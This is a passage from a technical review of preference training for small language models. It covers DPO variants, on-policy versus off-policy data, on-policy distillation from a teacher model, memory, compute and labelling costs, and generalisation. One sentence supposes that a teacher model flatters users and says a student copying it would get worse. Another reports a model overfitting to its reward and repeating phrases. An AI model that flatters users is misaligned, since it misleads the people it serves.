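The first part is DPO with a required margin $m$, and the second is APO-zero. In the report's example, $m$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

In the earlier example about the blue sky, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed by +2 and −7. If the responses have 20 and 28 tokens and $\beta$ is 5, the value Liquid AI used, the chosen response contributes 5 × 2 / 20 = 0.5 and the rejected one 5 × (−7) / 28 = −1.25. If the rejected response were 280 tokens long, the same total change would contribute only −0.125. Dividing by length stops a long response from dominating the margin through many small per-token changes.

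Liquid AI's account of this stage includes no comparison with training on purely off-policy pairs, so it doesn't show whether using the model's own responses improved LFM2.

### Where other models' responses worked better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on five models in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the responses came either from the models used to build the dataset or from the model being trained. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

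| Model | Before | Others' | Own | Others', then others' | Others', then own | Own, then others' | Own, then own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.41 | 7.24 | 4.85 | 9.27 | 7.65 | 7.08 | 5.75 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 | 6.44 | 4.92 | 5.73 | 5.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 | 23.77 | 33.28 | 22.22 | 19.16 |
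| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 | 27.83 | 40.57 | 36.36 | 44.52 |

In the first round of training, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models'. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, but after one round of training on those, its own were four times as effective.

Both small models did better with other models' responses in all three comparisons, and a first round of training on their own responses made each of them worse. The gaps are only 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the win rates are so low that chance alone could shift a score by nearly a point. But the direction was the same each time, and Phi-2 showed the same pattern with the SLiC loss. These results are the most direct evidence for models of this size, and they go against the view that a small model learns best from its own responses.

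Pythia-6.9B behaved like the small models, so size doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the stage of training. In what they call the preference injection stage, sampling from the model rarely produces a good response, so it needs varied responses from other sources. In the later preference fine-tuning stage, it needs high-quality responses, and its own become more useful.

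They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. With no earlier preference training, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama's responses and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's responses and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback. Llama's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, so being on-policy cannot explain why they were more useful in the second round. Zephyr gained more from its own responses, at 12.5 points, but without the adjustment for length they were no better than Llama's.

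Sun and colleagues also propose a test to run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the small model with each of two from the dataset. If the small model's responses win less than half the time across all prompts, the developer should train on the dataset. Before preference training, they won 23% of the time for Phi-2, 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 62% for Llama. (One caption in the paper defines the score the other way round, but only this definition fits the algorithm and the results.) The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 DPO comparisons. It amounts to using whichever source writes better responses, which for a model of 1 billion parameters will usually be the larger models.

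### Sampling better responses and grading them well

The formula from Kim and colleagues helps to explain why a weak model's own responses can fail as training data. DPO does not directly train the model towards a good response that is missing from the data, and a weak model's samples contain many mistakes and few good answers. One remedy is to draw several responses and keep the best. Kim and colleagues analyse this in a toy setting where each response is a single number and the reward falls with distance from a target. In this setting, keeping the best of several samples strengthens the training signal most when the model is far from the target.

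They also show that repeated rounds help. If each round samples from the latest policy and uses it as the new reference model, the distance from the target after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of what it was at the start, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance of the responses. With $\beta$ equal to $2\sigma_0^2$, half of the distance remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible response, which a weak model's samples are unlikely to do.

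The experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and a reward model picked the best of its samples as the chosen response. After one round of training, Tülu beat a model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and after two rounds in 58.6%. These gains are modest, and Tülu already wrote fairly well before this training.

Sampling also makes training depend more on the grader. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning* (Han and Zhang, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its reinforcement-learning method, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the response that earned 6 scores 6 − 2 = +4 and training makes it more likely, while the one that earned 1 scores 1 − 3.67 = −2.67 and becomes less likely.

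| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| SFT, all weights | 49.5% |
| SFT, LoRA | 57.5% |
| DPO, all weights | 60.5% |
| DPO, LoRA | 66.5% |
| RLOO, DeBERTa reward model | 69.5% |
| RLOO, two DistilBERT reward models | 53.0% and 53.5% |

DeBERTa and DistilBERT are compact networks for classifying text, and DistilBERT needs less computing power. With DeBERTa as the reward model, on-policy training beat DPO by only 3 points, or 6 of the 200 test prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall of about 16 points with the weaker reward models is much less likely to be chance. A 0.5-billion-parameter model can learn from its own responses, but a poor reward model can reduce its performance by more than switching from DPO would improve it. Even the model trained with DeBERTa sometimes repeated phrases, which Han and Zhang attribute to overfitting to the reward.

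### Scoring every token with a larger model

A preference label only ranks responses the small model has written, so if both are bad, the label contains no information about how to write a good one. On-policy distillation addresses this by having a stronger model, the teacher, score each token that the small model, the student, writes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method for language models to MiniLLM, a 2023 paper.

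Training minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The student generates a response, and in one forward pass the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token based on the tokens before it. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the reward is +0.18.

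Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter student model that was asked a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer was zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. A preference label on the whole response couldn't have shown where the mistake began.

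A label marking which of two responses is better carries at most one bit of information, or at most 0.19 bits if a random quarter of the labels are wrong. A teacher gives a 500-token response 500 scores, and can also give a whole distribution over possible next tokens at each position. Many of the scores are close to zero because student and teacher already agree, so the useful information doesn't grow strictly in proportion to length. Thinking Machines Lab still expects it to grow with the length of the response, whereas reinforcement learning with one reward per response yields a roughly fixed amount.

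The method is closely related to the classical one. If the reward in the reinforcement-learning objective is $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$. The teacher therefore serves as a reward model, and the student is trained to match whatever preferences the teacher acquired in its own training.

### How distillation compares with reinforcement learning

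Alibaba's Qwen team used this method for its small models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training student models, including those with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in two phases. The students first imitated responses from larger Qwen3 models, then wrote their own and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. According to the report, the two phases took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage process the team used for its largest models.

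The detailed comparison, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, covers the 8-billion-parameter model. AIME'24 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the teacher's responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
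| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on both tests with a tenth of the computing time. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, so only developers who already have a suitable teacher get this saving.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab extrapolated from a trend, without running the training, to estimate that reaching 70% by more SFT would have taken 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether someone else had already generated the teacher's responses. It used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, so a useful teacher evidently has to be better trained than its student but not larger.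 The lab calculated the computing required as if it had used the larger teacher.

In another test, Qwen3-8B-Base went through 70 steps of reinforcement learning, and the resulting model was then distilled back into the original. The distilled copy reached the same performance in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation is faster because it copies what reinforcement learning has to discover by trial and error, so the reinforcement learning still has to be done first.

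Small students can also improve quickly. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 24.1% in 50 steps and reached 30.1% after 250. This shows that distillation works at 1.7 billion parameters, but not that it has the same advantage over reinforcement learning as it did with the 8-billion-parameter model.

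### When the teacher's scores mislead

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's usefulness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's correct responses from its incorrect ones. The most capable teacher in the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with extra reinforcement learning, failed to improve the student. A teacher that writes very differently from the student may give low scores to correct but unfamiliar wording.

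The student's mistakes can also lead to situations unlike those the teacher was trained on. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple navigation task, in which the researchers trained teacher and student to head for different targets. When the directions differed by 30 or 45 degrees, the student learned to reach the teacher's target. At 60 degrees or more, it increasingly entered regions where the teacher's feedback was unreliable, especially late in the path. The method may therefore be least reliable when the student most needs help, because long responses from a weak student could cause the same problem.

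A low score also doesn't indicate what the student should have written instead. Song and Zheng explain that penalising a token mostly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely, so if the right token has almost no probability, it gains almost nothing. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) therefore adds the teacher's most likely token as guidance at every position. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' probabilities over a set of tokens that the teacher favours, and report a 19.8% improvement over scoring only the token the student wrote.

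A more common precaution is to start with off-policy data. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter student on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, then has the student write four responses to each of 50,000 other prompts. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab also started with imitation. Sun and colleagues describe stages in the same order, with other models' responses first and the model's own later.

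Reverse KL can also make a student's answers less varied, since it penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't but barely penalises it for leaving out good alternatives the teacher would give. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds forward KL, which rewards covering those alternatives, where the teacher's next-token predictions are uncertain. This raised the share of mathematics problems that students solved in at least one of eight attempts by 5.05 percentage points at 4 billion parameters, 2.39 at 1.7 billion and 1.37 at 0.6 billion. The smallest students may have gained less because they lack the capacity to reproduce several good approaches, or because fewer of the problems were simple enough for them to solve.

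### Whose preferences the student learns

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer can't use a teacher whose provider releases only its text. Comparing probabilities token by token also usually requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Fu and colleagues list mismatched tokens among the method's main causes of failure. These requirements favour an openly released teacher from the same family as the student. Ranking the student's own responses has neither restriction, because the judge needs only their text.

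The more basic objection is that the student learns to match the teacher, whose responses may not be the ones people prefer. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. But if the teacher flatters users or writes too much, copying it more closely makes the student worse.

However, students don't inherit all of their teachers' habits. Qwen3-0.6B learned from larger Qwen3 models, yet Blank and colleagues found that it gave up correct answers under pressure far less often than Qwen3-32B did. The risk also depends on the task. The comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning used mathematics and science questions, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of the teacher's preferences. Tone, length and when to refuse a request can't be checked against a correct answer, so a developer who cares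 about them would still need people to judge the student's responses.

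## What preference training costs in memory, computation and labelling

A training run can't start if it doesn't fit in the memory of the developer's graphics processor (GPU). For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of SmolLM2, developers have good ways around this limit, and a single run is cheap. Producing the preference data and repeating the run to find the right settings can easily cost more than that single run.

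### Memory for the models

In ordinary mixed-precision training, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes. Two bytes hold the weight, two hold its gradient, four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update. A frozen parameter needs only the two bytes for its weight.

DPO trains the policy and freezes the reference model, so in gigabytes it needs

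$$1.7 \times 16 + 1.7 \times 2 = 30.6$$

PPO trains a policy and a value network and freezes a reward model and a reference model. If all four are the same size, it needs

$$2 \times (1.7 \times 16) + 2 \times (1.7 \times 2) = 61.2$$

Neither total includes activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to compute gradients. The policy takes up 27 GB of DPO's 31 GB, so removing the reference model saves only about 4 GB, even though DPO keeps two models in memory.

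Measured memory use can be lower than the rule above predicts. Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, ran DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with batches of four and a limit of 128 tokens. Memory use peaked at 17.3 GB, compared with the 27 GB the rule predicts. They trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. If the optimiser's averages were also in that format, each trained parameter took 8 bytes and the two models took 15 GB, which fits the measurement.

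This shortcut can lose weight updates. A bfloat16 number has fewer than three significant digits, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is common in DPO, produces steps of about that size. In Huang and Galatolo's evaluation, the DPO model tied with its SFT starting point in 55% of comparisons. Lost updates would explain the ties, but so would a low learning rate or an indecisive judge.

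### Ways to save memory, and what they give up

The table shows how much of the total memory each main method still requires for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, excluding activations. The LoRA rows assume that the added weights equal 1% of the model's size.

| Method | Memory | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, all weights | 61 GB | – |
| DPO, all weights | 31 GB | New samples during training |
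| DPO, stored reference probabilities | 27 GB | Freedom to change the data cheaply |
| SimPO or ORPO | 27 GB | The pull back towards the starting model |
| DPO with LoRA | 3.7 GB | Unrestricted changes to the weights |
| DPO with LoRA, 4-bit frozen weights | 1.1 GB | Exact weights, and some speed |

LoRA saves by far the most memory. It freezes every original weight and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has 4.2 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have 65,536 in total, or 1.6% as many. Only the thin matrices need gradients and optimiser state. If the frozen weights are those of the SFT model, the reference model takes no extra memory either, because switching off the correction restores it.

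Restricting training to low-rank changes could limit what the model learns, but on Han and Zhang's 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO with LoRA did at least as well as DPO on all the weights.

Quantisation stores the frozen weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, 1.7 billion weights take 0.85 GB instead of 3.4 GB. Few developers of small models will need to save that much (about 2.5 GB), although the 105 GB saved on a 70-billion-parameter model can make training possible. The rounding can distort reward margins, and the GPU has to convert the weights back every time it uses them.

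The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it over the dataset once, save its probability for each response as a single number, and delete the model from memory. For 60,000 pairs, those numbers take about half a megabyte. The loss stays exactly the same, but new on-policy responses or a different length limit require another pass of the reference model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes another way to save GPU memory, which is to move the optimiser's state off the GPU while the reference model scores responses. Memory had peaked at that step in its DPO runs, and the change helped a 30-billion-parameter model fit.

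SimPO and ORPO have no reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, based on the ratio between the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, so one stage of training does the work of two. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token and requires a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

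The pair about the blue sky shows the difference. After some training, the policy gave the 20-token chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the 28-token rejected one −45. Measured against the reference model's values, as in DPO, the margin is a healthy 0.9. SimPO doesn't use the reference model and instead compares the averages per token, which are −2.0 for the chosen response and −1.6 for the rejected one. By that measure the policy still favours the wrong answer, so training continues to make large updates.

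Removing the reference model would cut DPO's 31 GB of memory by only 11%, because the policy's own training state remains. In tests with Llama-3-8B, *SimPO* (2024) reports about 10% less peak memory and 20% less run time than plain DPO. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) gives the memory figures as 69 GB per GPU for SimPO and 77 GB for DPO. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), DPO and the reference-free ORPO both ran on 40 GB cards because they needed more memory than the paper's own method, which ran on a 24 GB card.

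SimPO can make a model worse at following instructions. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that SimPO alone sometimes made a model depart from the instructions in its prompt, so the researchers added an SFT term. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on nine versions of a dataset. SimPO lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, with eight of the nine versions, while DPO lowered it with two. SimPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 were usually much larger than DPO's, so some developers will accept the lower IFEval scores. Those who only want to save memory can store the reference probabilities instead, which saves just as much and keeps the reference.

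A more radical approach drops gradients altogether. Zeroth-order training moves all the parameters slightly in some direction $\Delta$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses:

$$g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon}$$

If $g$ is positive, the update goes in the opposite direction to $\Delta$. The method needs no gradients or stored activations, but a random direction in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions is rarely useful. With random directions, Huang and Galatolo's model won 25.8% of comparisons with its SFT starting point and lost 37.4%. They then restricted the search to directions in which the model's internal activations differ between the chosen and rejected responses, and the model won 34.6% and lost 28.6%. At 2,048 tokens, this used 11.1 GB of memory, compared with 26.9 GB for DPO. The model performed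 about as well as the DPO model, which is less impressive if DPO had hardly changed the model it started from. Each update also takes three forward passes, so the method saves memory but not time.

### Output scores don't shrink with the model

At every position in a response, a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Qwen models have about 152,000 tokens. At 4 bytes per score, one pair of 2,048-token responses takes

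$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 152{,}000 \times 4 \approx 2.5 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 2.5 GB. A batch of four pairs takes 10 GB, and the gradients of the scores can take as much again. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Beside the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, 2.5 GB is minor, but it is two and a half times the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. LoRA and quantisation don't reduce it.

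Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, calculated the share of memory that these scores take up in ordinary training. The share is highest when a small model has a large vocabulary. With large batches spread over 16 GPUs, it was 89% for Gemma 2 2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and 65% for Llama-3-8B, with 128,000. It was 40% for Phi-3.5 Mini, which has about 4 billion parameters but a vocabulary of only 32,000.

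Developers can easily attribute the memory that output scores take up to something else. When Huang and Galatolo raised the token limit from 128 to 2,048, DPO's peak memory use rose by 9.7 GB, which they attributed to stored activations. If the responses filled the limit, one copy of the extra output scores, at 4 bytes per score, would take up 9.3 GB, so the scores may explain a good part of the rise.

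*From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how Siri trained Llama-3.2-1B on eight 40 GB GPUs with a recipe based on SmolLM3's. Siri had to cut the token limit in the preference stage from 24,576 to 8,192, and blamed the copy of the reference model. That explanation is open to similar doubt, because the copy takes only about 2.5 GB, while the output scores for one pair take 25 GB at the full length and 8 GB at the reduced length. The SFT stage handled 65,000 tokens on the same machine, so it cannot have stored every score on one GPU.

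Because of the shorter limit, Siri also had to leave out the long examples, the ones that taught the model to reason at length. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 27% to 21% in this stage, and Siri suspects the missing examples were partly responsible.

### Fused and chunked losses

Training doesn't need to keep all these scores. For each position, the loss uses only the log-probability of the token that is actually there, which is that token's score minus the logarithm of a sum over the vocabulary:

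$$\log p = s_{\text{token}} - \log\sum_{v} e^{s_v}$$

A chunked loss computes the scores for a few positions at a time, works out their share of the loss and the gradient, and then discards the scores. A fused loss combines these steps in one GPU program, which can hold small blocks of scores in the chip's fast internal memory and never write the full table of scores to the GPU's main memory.

Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Liger Kernel*, use both techniques. In their example, Gemma's scores for eight sequences of 4,096 tokens take 16.8 GB even at 2 bytes each. Across several popular models, their full set of optimised programs used 60% less memory than Hugging Face's versions and trained 20% faster. Using more chunks saves more memory but takes longer. Wijmans and colleagues avoid this trade-off by keeping the calculation in the chip's internal memory. For Gemma 2 2B, this cut the memory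 for the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training.

These figures are for next-token prediction. DPO adds up the same log-probabilities over each response, so similar savings should be possible, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such a saving in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA and computed output scores only for response tokens, skipping the prompts and padding. Peak memory fell from 23.6 GB to 14.7 GB per device, each step took slightly less time, and the rewards matched exactly. Randomly ignoring 40% of the response tokens as well saved only another 0.6 GB and changed the objective. Because skipping unnecessary scores doesn't change the objective, it makes sense to do that before shortening the responses or choosing a different loss.

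### Counting the operations

Running a model on one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about 4 more. DPO therefore needs 6 operations per parameter for the policy and 2 for the reference model. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the total is 13.6 billion operations per token.

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, and each response with its prompt has 500 tokens. One pass over the data then processes 60 million tokens and takes $8.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A GPU that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about a third of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's A100, would finish the pass in 2.3 hours.

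LoRA reduces computation by only about a quarter, because it avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights but still passes every token through every layer. Removing the reference model should also save a quarter, somewhat more than the 20% that *SimPO* reports. Recomputing activations instead of storing them is a common way to save memory, but it adds about 2 operations per parameter per token.

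DPO normally processes each pair's prompt twice, once with each response. *Preference Packing* (2026) describes a way to process it only once. With a 1,500-token prompt and two 250-token responses, this cuts the input from 3,500 tokens to 2,000, but it saves little when prompts are short. At each step, Wu and colleagues calculate gradients for only one of the two responses, chosen at random, and double its weight to keep the average update the same. This cut the training time for Qwen3-4B on eight processors from 188 minutes to 128. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 58.3% to 58.1% with one random seed and from 58.3% to 57.8% with another.

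Judging the data takes far more computation than training on it. A judge with 70 billion parameters doesn't need gradients, but at 2 operations per parameter it still uses 140 billion per token, ten times as many as training the small model. Reading the 60,000 pairs once would take 23 hours at the same speed. If the judge reads four responses per prompt so that the developer can pick two, the time doubles. Generating the responses with a 70-billion-parameter model takes as many operations as judging them, but more time, because the model writes one token after another.

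By this count, even Selective DPO, with its extra passes over the data, needs less computing than one reading by such a judge. This is also why pairs labelled by model size are appealing. A developer who downloads a finished dataset does none of this labelling, so the calculation matters most for new languages, specialised subjects and on-policy data, where suitable pairs don't exist yet.

### What a label costs

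To build their dataset, Melikidze and colleagues took about 60,800 prompts from UltraFeedback and generated a response to each with 30 models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Generating the 1.8 million responses took 600 GPU-hours, and scoring them with Qwen3-235B took another 600. Each response was scored in four separate passes, one each for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following.

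That works out at about 3,000 responses per GPU-hour. Scoring just two responses per prompt would take 40 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, each labelled pair would cost about 0.2 cents. Commercial judges have cost more. Tülu 3's developers spent roughly $10,000 on GPT-4o, or nearly 4 cents for each pair in the finished dataset.

Labels from people cost far more. If a labeller earns $20 an hour and needs three minutes to compare two responses, each label costs $1, and 60,000 labels cost $60,000 and take 3,000 hours. Having a second person label each pair doubles both figures. Experts and speakers of less common languages usually cost more. The wage and the reading time are assumptions, but halving either would still leave a wide gap.

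The judge's instructions also affect how much computation labelling takes. When Melikidze and colleagues let Qwen3-235B write out its reasoning before scoring, it was 15 times slower. They also concluded that reasoning made it less accurate, because its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%. But with reasoning, the judge gave equal scores to 11.3% of the pairs, while without it there were no ties. Breaking those ties at random would raise the reasoning judge's agreement to about 79%. Skipping the reasoning therefore probably lowers agreement by 2 or 3 points, which may still be worthwhile for a fifteenth of the computation.

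### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are expensive, it helps to label only the most useful pairs. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues' method, a reward model first estimates the quality of all 30 responses to each prompt and how uncertain each estimate is. The program selects two responses per prompt, the judge labels them, and the reward model trains on the new labels before the next batch of 64 prompts.

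DeltaUCB and DRTS are both designed to select pairs of responses that differ widely in quality, following Geng and colleagues. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference that the reward estimates allow. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.5, B has −1, give or take 0.5, and C has 0, give or take 2. A could beat B by at most 4 points but could beat C by up to 4.5, so DeltaUCB selects A and C, and the label also provides information about C, whose reward is the least certain. DRTS draws a random plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest.

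The table shows how DPO on each selection changed the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on four benchmarks.

| How the pair was selected | Responses judged per prompt | Change in average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two at random | 2 | +4.6 |
| Best of four and another of the four | 4 | +3.6 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | +13.7 |

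With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to outperform 60,000 random ones. About half of the full gain came from AlpacaEval 2, but mathematics and truthfulness also improved more than with random pairs. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate the gains.

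DRTS reduces the number of labels needed, but not the computation. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so 60,000 random pairs would take about 40 GPU-hours to write and 40 to judge. Choosing 10,000 pairs with DRTS still requires 30 responses per prompt, for a total of about 110 GPU-hours. The selected pairs are better, but they don't save computation when an AI judges them. With human labels at $1 each, needing 50,000 fewer would save $50,000. Melikidze and colleagues used only an AI judge, so nobody yet knows whether the method works as well with human labellers. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models remained competitive with all 30, and using it would reduce the computation needed to write the responses.

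Labelling by model size, the cheapest method in the table, had the best result. It would be a risky choice for a small model, because Curci and colleagues found that models of 1 to 4 billion parameters gained very little from pairs made by just two models. No one has tested ActiveUltraFeedback on models of that size, but it may suit them better than the last row of the table suggests. Its pairs come from many models and are labelled by a judge, the two features that helped in Curci and colleagues' experiments.

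### Paying for the same run many times

Developers usually need more than one training run to find good settings. For DPO, Melikidze and colleagues list three learning rates, two values of the KL setting and a choice of one or three passes over the data. Trying every combination takes 12 runs and 24 passes in total, or about 54 hours for the 1.7-billion-parameter example. Storing the reference probabilities would cut this to about 41 hours, because every pass after the first can reuse them.

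The list of settings for SimPO has 96 combinations and 192 passes. Each pass needs a quarter less computing than DPO's, but the full search would take about 325 hours. A developer could search more selectively, but a loss that reduces the computing for one run can still increase the total for the project if it has more settings to tune.

Random variation increases the number of runs needed. After DPO, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across five seeds. It was 0.4 points across five runs with the same seed, which still differ because the order of calculations on a GPU varies slightly. After SimPO, the standard deviation was 1.5 points. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so SimPO would need about 25 times as many as DPO. These figures are for an 8-billion-parameter model, and small models could vary more or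 less. Melikidze and colleagues' project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, including failed experiments, compared with roughly 1,200 for producing the dataset once.

### A run on one card

In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a single rented GPU with 48 GB of memory. They used batches of eight, a limit of 1,024 tokens and three passes over the data.

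The policy and the reference model take 9 GB by the 16-byte rule. Output scores for eight full-length pairs take 10 GB, and their gradients may take another 10 GB. The run fits on a 48 GB card with room for activations, but a 24 GB card would probably require a smaller batch or a fused loss.

Each model took about eight hours to train. At $10^{14}$ operations a second, a GPU could process 720 million training tokens in that time, four times as many as in three passes over the 60-million-token example. Unless the dataset was very large, the GPU must have run well below that speed. GPUs often do when training small models, because each step involves too little computation to use the processor fully. The operation counts are therefore best used to estimate a lower limit on training time.

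At $3 an hour, training one model cost about $24. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.9% to 34.4%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.7 points, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.4% to 15.0%. The best of the eight methods reached a win rate of 36.0%, which is also too close to DPO's result to establish a difference. Training with all eight methods took about 64 hours, and repeating each with five seeds would have taken about 13 days on the same card.

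## Whether the gains carry over to new prompts, domains and judges

AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 English prompts with one judge, but users will write other prompts. They may ask new questions of the same kind as those in the training data, ask about a new domain, such as cooking when the training pairs were about engineering, or write in another language. They may also prefer different answers from those the labellers preferred. Switching to a different LLM judge can change the measured results in the same way.

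Common benchmarks mostly test whether gains carry over to new prompts, which is the mildest of these changes. The held-out part of a preference dataset contains new prompts from the same source. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard take their prompts from elsewhere, but these are still general requests to a chat assistant, much like those in UltraFeedback. The judge barely changes either, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and a version of GPT-4 usually judges AlpacaEval 2. Tests with an answer key, such as GSM8K, need no judge, but they measure whether a model can solve problems rather than whether people like its responses.

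*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples halve the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of a response's features and that the data cover those features well. Like Im and Li's noise bound, this one applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees nothing about a new domain.

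### Early tests on unfamiliar inputs

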